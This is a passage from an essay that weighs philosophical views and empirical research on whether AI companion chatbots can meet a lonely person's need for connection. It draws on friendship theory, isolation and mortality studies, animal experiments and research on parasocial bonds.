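Weijers later tested the importance of relationships directly. He asked 140 American adults online whether the best thing for them would be to enter a machine that was much more enjoyable than ordinary life, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines and would never be in contact again, but that their own machine would provide enhanced versions of these people. In this group, 68% said yes.

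Weijers concludes that reality is worth much less to people without their family and friends in it. That fits the relation view, because it suggests that people who refuse the machine are often holding on to someone rather than to reality in general. But the second group is closer to Denise's position. Their loved ones are gone, a good imitation is available, and two thirds of them think they would do best to take it, even though they could stay outside and meet new people. Someone who holds the relation view can say that this group is making the best of a serious loss. The group may also just want the machine's other pleasures and the escape it offers from illness and disability. The results come from workshop slides, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures.

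These objections don't apply to Kagan's argument, because nobody in it has to move from one life to another. Defenders of the relation view can therefore give up Nozick's experience machine argument without losing their main argument.

### Robot carers and counterfeit friends

Philosophers applied the relation view to machines long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *In the hands of machines?* (Sparrow and Sparrow, 2006) examines proposals to have robots look after old people. Sparrow and Sparrow imagined a care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who see no people except each other and an occasional relative or social worker. They thought this would be a dystopia even if the robots did every task well.

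They argued that even a robot vacuum cleaner could leave a lonely resident worse off, because the resident may look forward to chatting with the cleaner it replaces. They expected budget pressure to turn any saving of labour into less human company. Their more philosophical argument was that robots can't meet old people's social and emotional needs, so offering imitations in place of real company is unethical as well as misguided. They also worried that residents would come to believe the robots cared about them and were pleased to see them.

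Yet they propose testing whether it is ethical to use such robots by asking older people whether they would want them, which fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument. If the residents said yes after careful discussion, that would be a reason to let them have the robots, but on the relation view it couldn't make the robots capable of meeting the need. The test makes more sense as a way to respect older people than as a way to find out what they need.

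Aristotle thought that faking friendship was worse than forging coins, because friendship is worth more than money. The philosopher Alexis Elder applies this comparison to social robots, arguing that they can look like friends without having what makes a friend valuable, just as a false coin can look like silver.

The comparison explains why something can be wrong even while everyone is satisfied. A shopkeeper with a forged coin in the till is poorer than he thinks, though he feels no different. But a forger passes his coin off as real, whereas Denise knows her chatbot is software, so it is more like the paper money in a board game. Her risk is closer to that of someone who knows the money is pretend and has no other savings. *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) finds that the company behind the apparent friend has real interests, since it profits from people's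 loneliness. A user can know that she is talking to a program and still give little thought to the company's interests.

Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies wellbeing, is more open to chatbot companionship. In *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Sventek quotes her definition of an ideal friendship as a close, enjoyable relationship that people build on shared activities and in which they care about each other for their own sake. Chatbots can't be ideal friends, because at present they can't care about us. But many human friendships aren't ideal either. A man may enjoy playing tennis with a partner who doesn't care much about him. Tiberius thinks chatbots can be good in this more limited way, because they can be fun, give useful advice and help some people learn to talk to others.

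Tiberius describes what makes friendships valuable, but someone who holds the relation view still has to say which kind of relationship people need. Requiring an ideal friend would be too demanding, since many people who seem to be doing fine have relatives and neighbours who care about them without sharing much of their lives. On a more plausible version, a person needs at least one relationship in which someone really cares about her, and can get the rest of her company from anyone or anything she enjoys. The same chatbot could then be a harmless extra for a woman with a devoted brother but a poor replacement for a woman who has nobody.

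Lott and Hasselberger also argue that Denise can't be a friend *to* her chatbot, because being a friend means caring about the other's good for its own sake, and a program has no good of its own. Helton similarly argues that a car does well when it runs smoothly, but only relative to what its owner wants or what cars are for, so servicing it isn't something one does for the car's sake. She thinks chatbots are like cars in this respect. If part of what people need is someone to look after, a chatbot doesn't provide that either, however fond of it they become.

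The roboticist Kate Darling argues against this view by comparing robots to pets. We love animals without expecting them to love us equally, and she thinks our relationships with robots could become another valuable kind. On caring *for* something, though, the comparison supports Lott and Hasselberger. A dog gets hungry and frightened whether or not its owner cares, so its owner can do things for its sake. A reader of Helton's post asked why a chatbot couldn't have desires, and so interests of its own. Helton answered that desires require feelings of pleasure and pain, which she thinks no chatbot has. She added that our visual system also learns and makes predictions, but nobody thinks it wants anything.

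### Friendly behaviour as evidence of care

The deceived businessman is a useful test of John Danaher's argument that a robot which behaves as consistently as a human friend deserves the same credit. The man's family behaved lovingly towards him for decades without loving him, so consistent friendly behaviour towards someone isn't enough for love, even if it is all he ever sees. Danaher could answer that their behaviour wasn't consistent, because the man's wife was having an affair and his business partner was stealing from the firm. An observer who followed them would soon have found out. A chatbot doesn't secretly betray the user in these ways, so perhaps it meets Danaher's standard even though the family doesn't.

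This answer improves Danaher's position, but it also shows how much of our evidence that friends care comes from outside our conversations with them, such as what they give up for us and how they talk about us when we aren't there. A chatbot gives up nothing by being patient at two in the morning. Its makers could also make it speak coldly tomorrow by changing its instructions, and it is hard to imagine a real friend's concern being removed so easily. Coggins (2025) adds that friends tell each other the truth about their lives, which a robot can't do. For example, if Denise's chatbot says it has had a tiring day, the statement is false.

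Dan Weijers and Nick Munn reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Most traditional accounts of friendship require each friend to feel love or something like it. Weijers and Munn (2022) call this the "appropriate sentimentality criterion" and reject it because they think the feelings are only a proxy for what matters. In *Can we be friends with AI?*, Munn and Weijers say that what matters is that most of the interactions are rewarding and that each side has positive intentions towards the other.

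Munn and Weijers have a point about feelings, since someone who drives a friend to hospital at three in the morning may feel only tired and annoyed and still be a good friend. But their account is compatible with the relation view, because it too depends on a fact about the other side, which is whether they have positive intentions. The businessman's wife lacked them, so on this account too he was missing something he couldn't feel. The disagreement is about whether a chatbot can have intentions towards Denise. Helton notes that some theorists credit language models with beliefs or intentions, though this is controversial. If they are right, a chatbot might meet Munn and Weijers's condition without having feelings, and someone who holds the relation view would have to decide whether goodwill without feeling counts as care. I doubt it does, because someone who cares about Denise would mind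 if things went badly for her, and it is hard to see how anything could mind without being able to feel.

### A system that could care

The relation view doesn't require the one who cares to be human. Tiberius limits her claim to chatbots as they are now. Meyer, in *Can Chatbot Friendships Make Us Happy?*, denies that today's chatbots understand us, but allows that there may one day be robots with feelings "who can love us like human friends do now". If such a system knew Denise, cared about her and acted on that care, she would have actual connection, and the relation view would count her need as met, just as it would if a person moved in next door and became her friend.

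Consciousness alone wouldn't make a chatbot care about Denise. Billions of conscious people don't care about her because they have never heard of her, and a conscious chatbot might not be interested in her. Meyer thinks a system would also need something very like human emotions to understand hers. Lott and Hasselberger instead require that it have a good of its own, which they think living organisms have and software doesn't. On their account, improving today's programs wouldn't be enough, however convincing they became.

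The system's affection for Denise could be its own even if a company had built it to care. Parents don't choose to love their newborn children, and evolution had a good deal to do with that love, but nobody thinks the children are missing out. It would be more worrying if the company could switch the affection off, though this would make the relationship insecure rather than fake.

Such a system would also be less convenient. If it had interests of its own, Denise would have to consider them, and she might do wrong by ignoring it for a month or deleting it when she got bored. She finds her present chatbot restful partly because she doesn't have to worry about its needs, the way she would with a friend who could be hurt.

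It would be hard to tell when such a system had arrived, since today's chatbots already produce the words a caring one would use. Two women could have identical conversations with two different systems, only one of which cared about its user. On the relation view, only one of the women would have what she needed, and no questionnaire could show which.

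## The view that the need is for whatever keeps people well

On the function view, people need company because going without it harms them, so anything that prevents the harm meets the need. Someone who holds this view would ask how the two women were getting on, for instance whether they slept well and had help when they fell ill, rather than which of the two systems cared about its user.

If a need is something people are harmed by lacking, as Baumeister and Leary held, then Denise's case is partly a medical question, which evidence could settle without anyone deciding whether a chatbot has a mind.

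### Which harms count

The function view is informative only if its defender can describe the harms without mentioning company. If having nobody who cares about you is itself a harm, then only care can prevent it, and the function view becomes the relation view. So the harms must be ones a doctor could recognise without knowing anything about the patient's social life, such as distress, illness and early death.

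Suppose a pill prevented every effect of isolation on the heart and immune system. Denise takes it each morning, wears an alarm pendant in case she falls, and talks to her chatbot in the evenings, which keeps her from being unhappy. She suffers none of the listed harms, so the function view implies that she needs no more company than she has.

Many people will find that hard to believe. A defender can say we doubt the story because friends do so many small jobs that no set of devices would cover them all. A friend notices a new cough, knows a good plumber and talks you out of lending money to your cousin. That reply is fair for the devices we have. But if devices did cover everything, the defender would have to accept that Denise needed nothing more, just as the hedonist had to accept that an unloved woman who felt loved had all the company she needed.

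### Loneliness as a signal

The neuroscientist John Cacioppo, a pioneer of research on loneliness, compared it to hunger and pain. Low blood sugar makes people hungry, which moves them to eat long before they starve, and pain makes them look after an injured limb. In *Loneliness Across Phylogeny and a Call for Comparative Studies and Animal Models* (2015), Cacioppo and his colleagues argue that loneliness similarly moves people to repair their relationships or find others.

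They think this response evolved because animals on their own are in danger. Predators pick off fish at the edge of a shoal, and fish have evolved to swim to the middle when one attacks. A rat pup that loses contact with its mother makes an ultrasonic cry, and she stops nursing the others, searches outside the nest and brings it back. Her touch then quiets the pup, so its distress ends when it is back with her. If a warm rag had quieted the pup before she responded, she might never have come for it.

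How distressing a separation is depends on who is missing. Titi monkeys, which form lasting pairs, produced more of the stress hormone cortisol after an hour away from their mates, but squirrel monkeys, which don't pair off, did not. When experimenters took infants from their mothers, the squirrel monkeys reacted and the titi monkeys didn't. If people are at all similar, a chatbot may do more for someone who misses conversation than for a widow who misses her husband.

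Loneliness also differs from hunger because it can drive people away from what they lack. *This too shall pass* describes two opposing motives in lonely people, one to seek company and one to protect themselves from others who might be hostile. *Loneliness as Cause* quotes an account of how this can become a loop, in which lonely people watch for signs of rejection, remember the worst parts of social events, expect more of the same, and then behave in ways that help bring it about.

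Like Baumeister and Leary's evolutionary explanation, this one doesn't establish what anyone needs now. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, but Denise, who is fifty-four, may not care about leaving any. The function view therefore depends on the further claim that going without company harms *her*.

### Social homeostasis

Homeostasis is how a body keeps something steady, such as its temperature. In *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis* (2019), Matthews and Tye propose that animals regulate social contact in the same way. A detector registers the amount and quality of the animal's contact. A control centre compares this with a set point, the level the animal expects. If contact falls short, "effector" systems make the animal more alert and more eager for company until contact returns to the expected level.

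When Denise moves to a new town, the number of good conversations in her week drops from ten to one. Her brain would register the drop against what she is used to, and she would become restless and low. She might then ring her sister, or say yes to a neighbour's invitation she would once have turned down. The distress would fade if this led to regular company, but otherwise the emergency systems would stay on. Matthews and Tye speculate that this causes the illnesses that go with long-term loneliness, because responses that help for a few days, such as raised stress hormones, do damage over years.

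They acknowledge that much of this is conjecture. They can only guess which brain circuits do what, and most of their evidence comes from rodents that spent less than a week alone.

A study of people provides some support. Tomova and her colleagues (2020) had volunteers spend ten hours without food and, on another occasion, ten hours without social contact. A region of the midbrain responded to food cues after the fast and to social cues after the isolation, and the response was stronger in people who reported more craving. Other regions responded differently to the two cravings, so the likeness to hunger is only partial. The US health agency NCCIH, in *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses to Social Isolation* (2020), notes that the researchers left open how much and what kind of contact would end the craving.

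*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* reports on forty people aged 16 to 19 who spent a few hours alone in a room, once with access to online contact and once without. They felt less lonely when they could go online. So online contact can help, at least for a few hours, though the teenagers could reach real people, including ones who already knew them.

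The set point can also move. Matthews and Tye suggest that after a big change, such as leaving home, a person may come to expect less contact, and that this can be healthy because it switches the alarm off. Whether it would be healthy for Denise depends on how loneliness harms people. If the harm comes from years of stress, expecting less protects her. But if it comes from having nobody to drive her to hospital, she is in as much danger as before and no longer feels it.

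### Food and appetite suppressants

Scientists have separated the signal from the shortage most cleanly in mice. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) kept female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with their cage-mates. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more it sought contact, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days. They found one group of brain cells that was active during isolation and another that became active on reunion.

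They then used light to control the isolation cells. When they switched the cells on in mice that lived in groups, the mice sought more contact, although they already had company. When they suppressed the cells in mice that had been alone, the mice sought less contact, although their situation hadn't improved. Suppressing the cells worked like an appetite suppressant, which reduces hunger without providing food.

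Liu and colleagues also tried substitutes. Mice that could hear and smell their sisters through a perforated divider, but couldn't touch them, were as eager for contact after three days as mice kept entirely alone. But after thirty trips through a tunnel lined with soft cloth, isolated mice sought noticeably less contact with other mice, while trips through a bare tunnel made no difference. The team recorded only fifteen isolation cells, and running through the cloth tunnel reduced activity in more than 90% of them. A second strain of mice showed no preference for the cloth.

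Liu and colleagues call this effect satiety, which implies that the cloth met the mice's need for contact. It could instead have suppressed their drive to seek contact without meeting the need. Telling which happened requires knowing what harm mice suffer from living alone and whether the cloth prevents it. Matthews and Tye cite studies in which laboratory mice and rats lived longer in company than alone, even without predators, so one test would be whether a mouse living alone with a cloth tunnel also lives longer. The experiment measured contact-seeking and brain activity, which can't show whether the cloth prevents harm.

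Relief from loneliness is poor evidence on its own that the need for connection has been met, because many things provide it. *Experience of loneliness on well-being among young individuals* describes an experiment by Poerio and colleagues in which lonely people felt more connected after daydreaming about time with someone close to them, without any contact. Matthews and Tye report that rats took more alcohol and opioids after a day alone, and that living with other rats reversed this. Any relief the opioids gave the rats would not show that their need for company had been met.

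Denise's chatbot might act like food if the distress of loneliness does the damage. Her evenings are no longer stressful, so if stress was harming her heart, the chatbot is protecting it as a friend would. But if the damage comes from the lack of people, and distress would have led her to find some, the chatbot acts like an appetite suppressant. Both could be true, because her blood pressure could drop while she still has nobody to call if she falls in the kitchen.

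If loneliness has made a person wary of others, relief from it might help her accept an invitation, just as a painkiller can let someone with a bad back do the exercises that mend it. The comparison with food leaves out this more hopeful possibility. Finding out whether it happens often enough to matter would take studies that follow users over time.

Some people can't act on the signal. In his New Yorker essay *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2025) worries about a world without loneliness, because he thinks its discomfort teaches people how to get on with others. But he makes an exception for people who can do nothing about it, especially some who are elderly or cognitively impaired. If a man has advanced dementia and his friends have died, feeling lonely won't lead him to make new ones. He loses nothing when an AI companion suppresses that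 feeling, so on the function view the comfort is a plain gain, even if it leaves other harms untouched.

### Harlow's monkeys

Liu and colleagues modelled their cloth tunnel on a much older experiment. In the 1950s many researchers thought infants became attached to their mothers because mothers fed them. The psychologist Harry Harlow took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers the day after birth and raised each one alone with two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in terry cloth. According to *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*, only the wire mother provided milk. The infants still spent far more time clinging to the cloth one.

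*A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* reports that monkeys raised with the wire mother had worse psychological problems later in life than those raised with the cloth one. It also describes an infant that was used to a heated surrogate. When the experimenters replaced the surrogate with a cold one, the infant approached it less and explored its surroundings less, but it recovered when the warm one came back. This was a single animal, but it suggests that an object with no mind could make an infant braver.

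It didn't make the infants grow up normally. *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity* says that isolated infants became isolated adults. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that monkeys separated early from their mothers, some of them raised alone, showed signs of depression and repeated the same movements. Many of these effects seemed to reverse when the monkeys spent time with younger ones. According to *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, Harlow concluded that infants need affection and normal social life to acquire social skills and develop healthily.

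The cloth surrogate relieved the infant's immediate distress but did not prevent another harm that took years to appear. On the function view, it therefore did not meet the infant's need. Someone who watched only the first few weeks would have seen a frightened infant run to the cloth, hold on and calm down, and might well have concluded that it had what it needed.

The experiment is still a weak guide to Denise. Harlow's monkeys never had the chance to learn to live with other monkeys, whereas she has half a century of practice with people. The monkeys also had no other company, while most people who use AI companions have at least some. And unlike a cloth cylinder, a chatbot answers, remembers and can suggest calling a friend. The comparison is more worrying for a child who does much of her early talking with a companion that never gets upset or needs a turn to speak, though no one has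 tested the effect experimentally.

### Isolation, loneliness and early death

The best evidence of serious harm in adults comes from studies that record people's social lives and then track who dies. Many of these studies measure isolation and loneliness separately, which matters for the function view because a chatbot can change how lonely Denise feels but can't add a person to her life.

Løvsletten and Brenn (2024), in *Social isolation and loneliness and their association with all-cause mortality*, used data from a Norwegian study that enrolled 9,061 women and 8,735 men aged 25 to 69 in 1994–95. By November 2023, 3,729 of them had died. The most isolated women died at 1.37 times the rate of the least isolated women, and the most isolated men at 1.41 times the rate of the least isolated men (both figures are hazard ratios).

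Reviews that pool many such studies find a similar risk from isolation but differ about loneliness. An influential 2015 review by Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues covered 70 studies. According to *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, it found that isolation, loneliness and living alone each raised the likelihood of early death by 26% to 32%, which would make feeling lonely about as dangerous as being alone. Later reviews have found a lower risk from loneliness than from isolation. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone*, which covers 86 studies of older adults, gives hazard ratios of 1.35 for isolation and 1.14 for loneliness. *Loneliness without an epidemic* cites a review by Wang and colleagues (2023), covering 90 studies and 2.2 million people, that found almost the same figures, 1.32 and 1.14.

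Taken at face value, the later figures are evidence against the idea that a chatbot could prevent most of the harm. If loneliness carries a smaller risk than isolation, ending Denise's loneliness would remove only the smaller risk, because she would still be isolated. But loneliness is harder to measure than isolation. People can count their friends fairly accurately, while the Norwegian study recorded loneliness as a yes or a no, and many people are reluctant to say yes. Such crude measurement usually makes a risk look smaller than it is. The results of the 86 studies also varied widely with participants' age, sex and location.

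Some evidence suggests that feeling lonely is harmful in itself. Cacioppo and colleagues describe a study of older Americans in which loneliness predicted death over six years, and neither health habits nor objective facts, such as being married or living near family, could explain the link. If that is right, two people with equally many social ties can face different risks because one of them feels alone.

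These studies can't easily rule out that illness comes first. A man with failing lungs might stop going to the pub, lose touch with his friends, feel lonely and die, all because of his lungs. *Loneliness and all-cause mortality in the United States* compared tens of thousands of people who had a diagnosis of loneliness in their medical records with similar people who didn't. The lonely group died at 1.52 times the rate of the others in the first year. Among those still alive after that year, the study's survival figures imply a rate only about 1.17 times as high over the next four years. One would expect such a drop if doctors often record loneliness in patients who are already declining. Some excess risk remains, so prior illness may explain only part of the link.

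Inflammation is one way a poor social life could cause disease, but here too the findings are mixed. *Relationship Between Social Isolation, Loneliness, and Systemic Inflammation* reports that, in three groups in Denmark, Britain and New Zealand, people who lived alone had higher levels of one marker of chronic inflammation but not of two others that doctors use more often. Loneliness in middle age was also associated with the first marker. So both being isolated and feeling lonely may affect the body, perhaps in some of the same ways.

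### Perceived and received support

Psychologists who study social support make a similar distinction. Received support is the help a person actually gets, such as a lift to hospital or an hour of someone's attention. Perceived support is her belief that people would help if she asked. When psychologists measure both, they often find that perceived support is more closely associated with good health and low distress. In a 2014 review, Cacioppo and Cacioppo likewise focus on the health risk of feeling isolated.

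This seems to support the experience view. If believing that others would help does more for people than the help itself, perhaps Denise only needs the belief. But another explanation is that people get the most help when they are ill, bereaved or out of work, so those who receive a lot of it are often doing badly for other reasons. A study that didn't adjust for this would make help from neighbours look harmful.

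Even if the belief is what helps, it usually has a basis. For example, a woman may think her brother would come because he came last time. These studies mostly compare people who are roughly right about their friends and relatives, so they provide little evidence about what happens to someone whose belief is false.

Denise's belief is true but narrow. She can count on her chatbot to listen at any hour, but she knows it can't collect her from hospital. A questionnaire about whether she has someone to talk to might show a large improvement since last year, while one about who would look after her if she were ill would show none. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* found that support of the first kind predicted less loneliness a few months later, but also more anxiety about dealing with people.

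### The health of people who use AI companions

None of these studies shows how AI companions affect health. Most of the participants didn't have one; the Norwegians, for example, answered their first questions in 1994. The studies also measure isolation by counting contact with people. *The unique and synergistic effects of social isolation and loneliness*, which followed almost 10,000 adults for twenty years, scored them on having a partner and on monthly contact with children, siblings and friends. Denise would get the same score with or without her chatbot, so a study of this kind would classify her as isolated even if the chatbot had removed all the health risk of isolation.

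The hazard ratio for loneliness also doesn't establish that relieving loneliness with a chatbot would lower the risk of death. People who aren't lonely usually have friends, and those friends may be what keeps them alive. Someone who stops feeling lonely because of a chatbot doesn't thereby gain the other things that people who aren't lonely tend to have.

No published study seems to have followed users of AI companions to see whether they become ill or die sooner, or tracked their stress hormones over months of use. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a July 2026 review, describes even the evidence that companion chatbots reduce loneliness as still emerging. It also says that researchers have documented harms in some groups but have not established how common these harms are or what causes them.

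The research closest to a health trial is on companion robots, and it is small. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Those with the robot improved more on loneliness, isolation and depression. In work on another robot, some groups of users scored lower on loneliness and depression afterwards, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The two-month study was far too short to show an effect on heart disease.

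A trial that measured deaths would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of people who aren't lonely die within five years. With a hazard ratio of 1.14, about 11.3% of lonely people would. Even if a chatbot removed that entire difference, researchers would have to follow roughly 8,500 lonely people with the chatbot and another 8,500 without it for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Blood pressure, sleep and stress hormones would change much sooner, and a far smaller trial could measure them. Such a trial could show whether the chatbot prevents the damage that stress does, but not how Denise would manage after a stroke, when she would need someone to notice that she hadn't answered the door.

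## The view that AI companions meet part of the need

On the partial view, company consists of many different things, and an AI companion can supply some of them. For example, the same friend might listen to Denise complain about work one night and notice the next day that she hasn't answered the door, but listening and noticing are different things to get from someone.

Robert Weiss, the sociologist who separated social from emotional loneliness, held a similar view of human relationships. In 1974 he listed six things they provide: close attachment, a place among people with shared concerns, someone to look after, reassurance of one's worth, reliable help, and guidance. He thought people usually get these from different relationships and feel the lack of each differently. Cheung and colleagues later found that people who went to different people for different emotional needs, such as one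 friend to cheer them up and another to share their anger, had greater wellbeing than people whose relationships each served many needs. If different people can meet different needs, perhaps an AI companion can meet some of them.

### What an AI companion supplies

A slightly longer list than Weiss's is more useful for judging chatbots: comfort, being heard, shared activity, practical help, being needed, membership of a group, and a bond that lasts. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) make a similar comparison and reach a mixed verdict. They compare chatbots with what close relationships do for people, according to fifty years of research.

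Comfort is the part of the need that a chatbot meets most fully, because comfort is a feeling. If Denise is upset after a call with her manager and the chatbot calms her down, she has been comforted, regardless of the source. The main exception is touch. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a paper on people who use companion chatbots and general assistants, one user says their Replika can't provide physical contact.

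Smith and colleagues accept that chatbots can respond in ways that people find supportive, and Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports research in which feeling understood and validated tended to make people feel close to a chatbot. But being heard by a person also means that someone else knows what was said. If Denise tells her sister that she is waiting for a biopsy result, her sister may worry, ring her on the day and tell their brother. If Denise tells only a chatbot, it may ask about the result later, but nobody in her life will know about the biopsy.

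A chatbot can share some activities but not others. Denise and the chatbot can do a crossword, invent a detective story or plan what to plant along the fence, but it can't dig the bed with her or visit in April to see whether the tulips came out.

Likewise, AI companions can give some kinds of practical help but not others. Gabriel and Schneider point out that your favourite film star won't help you move house, and that a musician you love won't bring you soup when you are ill. A chatbot can help more than either of them, by explaining a hospital letter, drafting a complaint to the landlord or, if it has access to a delivery service, ordering the soup. But Denise still needs a person to lift things, drive her to the hospital and sit with her in the waiting room.

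A chatbot does much worse at making Denise needed. Smith and colleagues argue that chatbots make only superficial requests, so people can't get the benefits of negotiating with a partner or making sacrifices for one. Denise's chatbot asks how her day went, but it never needs a lift to the station when she would rather stay in. There is some evidence that giving matters. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, people who gave away a $10 gift card reported a bigger drop in loneliness than people who kept one. The result is only suggestive, because giving away a gift card is very different from looking after an ageing parent.

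Some users feel that they owe their chatbot something, and a participant in *Digital Companionship* asked what ethical obligations a partner in such a relationship has. A company could encourage this feeling by having the chatbot tell Denise that it missed her. She might then feel needed, but the chatbot wouldn't actually need her unless it could do badly without her.

Group membership is harder still for a private chatbot to supply. If Denise misses choir on a Thursday, somebody asks where she was. A soap opera may do more for her here than her chatbot does, because millions of people follow the same characters and she can talk about them with others, while no one else has met her chatbot's persona. Users of AI companions have found groups, but the groups consist of other users. *Chatbots as social companions* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2023) reports that Replika's forum on Reddit had 60,000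 members in early 2023. A member who went there to talk about her companion would have met people who recognised her name and noticed when she stopped posting.

A sailor with plenty of salt beef and biscuit still got scurvy, and more beef didn't help him. If companionship also has parts, and more of one can't make up for the lack of another, then another sympathetic listener would do little for Denise, who already has one available at any hour. She would gain more from a neighbour who needed her to feed the cat.

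Someone who holds the relation view may object that the parts are worth less when they come separately. "You'll get through this" means more from a sister who has watched Denise get through a divorce, and who will be there if she doesn't. That seems right about some parts, such as reassurance, which depends on who gives it and what they know. But people also get real comfort from a nurse they will never see again, and a stranger's good advice about a boiler is as useful as a brother's. So some parts need to come together, but a chatbot could supply others on their own.

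Anyone can add to a list like this, so it also needs a criterion for what belongs. If company is a need in the strict sense, each part has to prevent some serious harm, and the evidence for that is uneven. Isolated people do die earlier, but the studies can't show which missing part of company is responsible. Gabriel and Schneider report that close relationships and a feeling of belonging to society at large each predict wellbeing independently of the other. This supports dividing the need into at least two parts, but nobody has shown the same for all seven.

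### Television presenters and chatbots

People formed relationships with performers who couldn't hear them long before chatbots. In 1956 the American sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term "parasocial" for the bonds that audiences form with performers on radio and television. The performer looks into the camera and chats as if to a friend, and the viewer comes to feel that she knows him. She can stop watching, but she can't change what he talks about. Horton and Wohl described these relationships as one-sided, controlled by the performer and unable to develop mutually.

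Kirk and colleagues also apply the term to chatbots, but chatbots only partly fit Horton and Wohl's description. Denise can change the subject whenever she likes. Her messages affect the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot brings up last week's conversation when they talk this week. Smith and colleagues consider this a real resemblance to close relationships, because people and chatbots influence each other and talk often about many things.

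Denise's connection with her chatbot is still partly one-sided, though in a different way from her connection with a television presenter. The presenter can care about people but has never heard of her. If she wrote to him, he might write back and mean it. Her chatbot takes in everything she types but, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't care about her at all. She could in principle become friends with the presenter by meeting him, whereas more contact with the chatbot gets her more of what she already has.

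The student magazine Spiegeloog describes viewers' relationships with live-streamers as "one-and-a-half" sided, because streamers on sites such as Twitch broadcast to huge audiences but can reply to individual viewers. When a streamer reads out a viewer's joke, the viewer briefly has the attention of someone who might have liked it.

A chatbot can respond to what you say, which makes it both more useful and riskier than a presenter or a film character. A film character can cheer you up, but if you are furious with your brother, it can't respond to your anger and calm you down, as a chatbot can. But a chatbot can also agree that your brother is impossible, and Smith and colleagues warn that chatbots may reinforce undesirable behaviour.

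### Photographs, favourite programmes and other substitutes

Psychologists who study such one-sided bonds and other stand-ins for company call them social surrogates. In *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*, Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016) sort them into three kinds: fictional worlds that people lose themselves in, particular celebrities or characters, and reminders of people they know, such as old photographs or the food they ate as children.

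Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles introduced the phrase "social snacking" in 2005 for the use of reminders of other people. Someone far from home, for example, rereads a letter to keep going until they can see the people they miss. Troisi and Gabriel (2011), in *Chicken soup really is good for the soul*, cite their work for the idea that photographs and letters can represent close others. Later researchers used the term more loosely. *Solutions to the problem of diminished social interaction* (2008) reports a survey of 240 people, in which those who felt more alone talked to themselves more and used the television for company more. A diary study of 66 people found the same pattern, and those who felt more alone also sang more. These correlations suggest that lonely people turn to social snacking, but they can't show that it helps.

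The best-known experiments on whether it helps come from Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009), in *Social surrogacy*. They ran four studies, which *A Warm TV Can Drive Away Feelings of Loneliness and Rejection* (2009), a press release from the University at Buffalo, describes:

- In a survey of 701 students, people reported turning to favourite programmes when they felt lonely, and feeling less lonely while they watched.
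- Some of 102 students first wrote an essay designed to make them want company. They then wrote for longer about a favourite programme, but not about one they didn't care for.
- Among 116 participants, thinking about a threat to a close relationship lowered self-esteem and mood and made people feel rejected. Writing about a favourite programme prevented this, while writing about whatever happened to be on did not.
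- Another 222 people wrote about a favourite programme, a programme they watched when nothing else was on, or an academic success. Those who wrote about the favourite had fewer thoughts of loneliness and exclusion afterwards.

The comparison with "whatever is on" strengthens the design by helping to rule out the possibility that any distraction would have worked. But participants in the three experiments wrote for a few minutes rather than watching anything, and the researchers measured them straight afterwards.

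Later attempts to find the effect have been less successful. *No Evidence for Social Surrogacy in Fostering Intentions to Follow Social Distancing* (2021) had 534 people play an online ball game in which the other players either included or ignored them. Some then imagined their favourite television show, but this did not help them recover from being ignored. *Can Recalling A Game with Social Surrogates Replenish Belonging?*, part of a dissertation, adapted the third of Derrick's studies to video games. All 359 participants wrote about a time someone close had rejected them. Half then wrote about a role-playing game with many characters, and the rest about a game like Tetris. The two groups felt almost the same level of belonging (6.37 against 6.27), a difference small enough for the author to treat as zero.

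That null result is weakened by the possibility that there was no hurt left for the characters to relieve. By the end, even the people who wrote about Tetris felt as much belonging as they had before recalling the rejection. But the same could happen in ordinary life. If a small rejection fades in ten minutes whatever people do, those who watch a favourite programme may credit it with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

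Lotun and colleagues (2024) found that people rated one-sided bonds as better at meeting emotional needs than acquaintances are, Euronews (2024) reports. In the first study, 1,688 YouTube viewers rated four relationships on tasks such as cheering them up when they were sad. Close friends and family came first, then the YouTuber they felt they knew best, then an acquaintance, and last a YouTuber they hardly knew. A second study of 501 adults in Britain and America, which also covered celebrities and fictional characters, found the same order.

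It isn't surprising that people rate a favourite performer above someone they barely know. The YouTubers also recruited the first sample, and the second study took only people who already had a strong one-sided bond, about half of those who applied. The researchers acknowledge that they measured what people believe these bonds can do for them, which may differ from what the bonds actually do. In a third study, people who had just recalled being hurt by someone close didn't, on average, rate their YouTuber as more responsive than other participants did.

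Enthusiasts for surrogates claim more than this evidence supports. A University at Buffalo press release, *From watching reruns to relationships, there are many ways of feeling connected* (2020), claims that unconventional ways of feeling connected meet critical social needs just as well as family or romance. It quotes Shira Gabriel, who worked on many of these studies, comparing social life to a fuel tank that people can fill however they like. But four years later, Gabriel and Schneider argued that feeling part of something larger and having close relationships are in effect separate needs. They think programmes and celebrities can meet the first but not the second, because healthy people know that the characters aren't their friends.

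They support this with a survey and four diary studies covering more than 2,700 people. In these studies, surrogates protected people from rejection by making them feel connected in general, rather than through a particular relationship. If so, a soap opera and a chatbot may meet different parts of the need for connection, because a soap opera offers a group of people while a chatbot offers something closer to a confidant.

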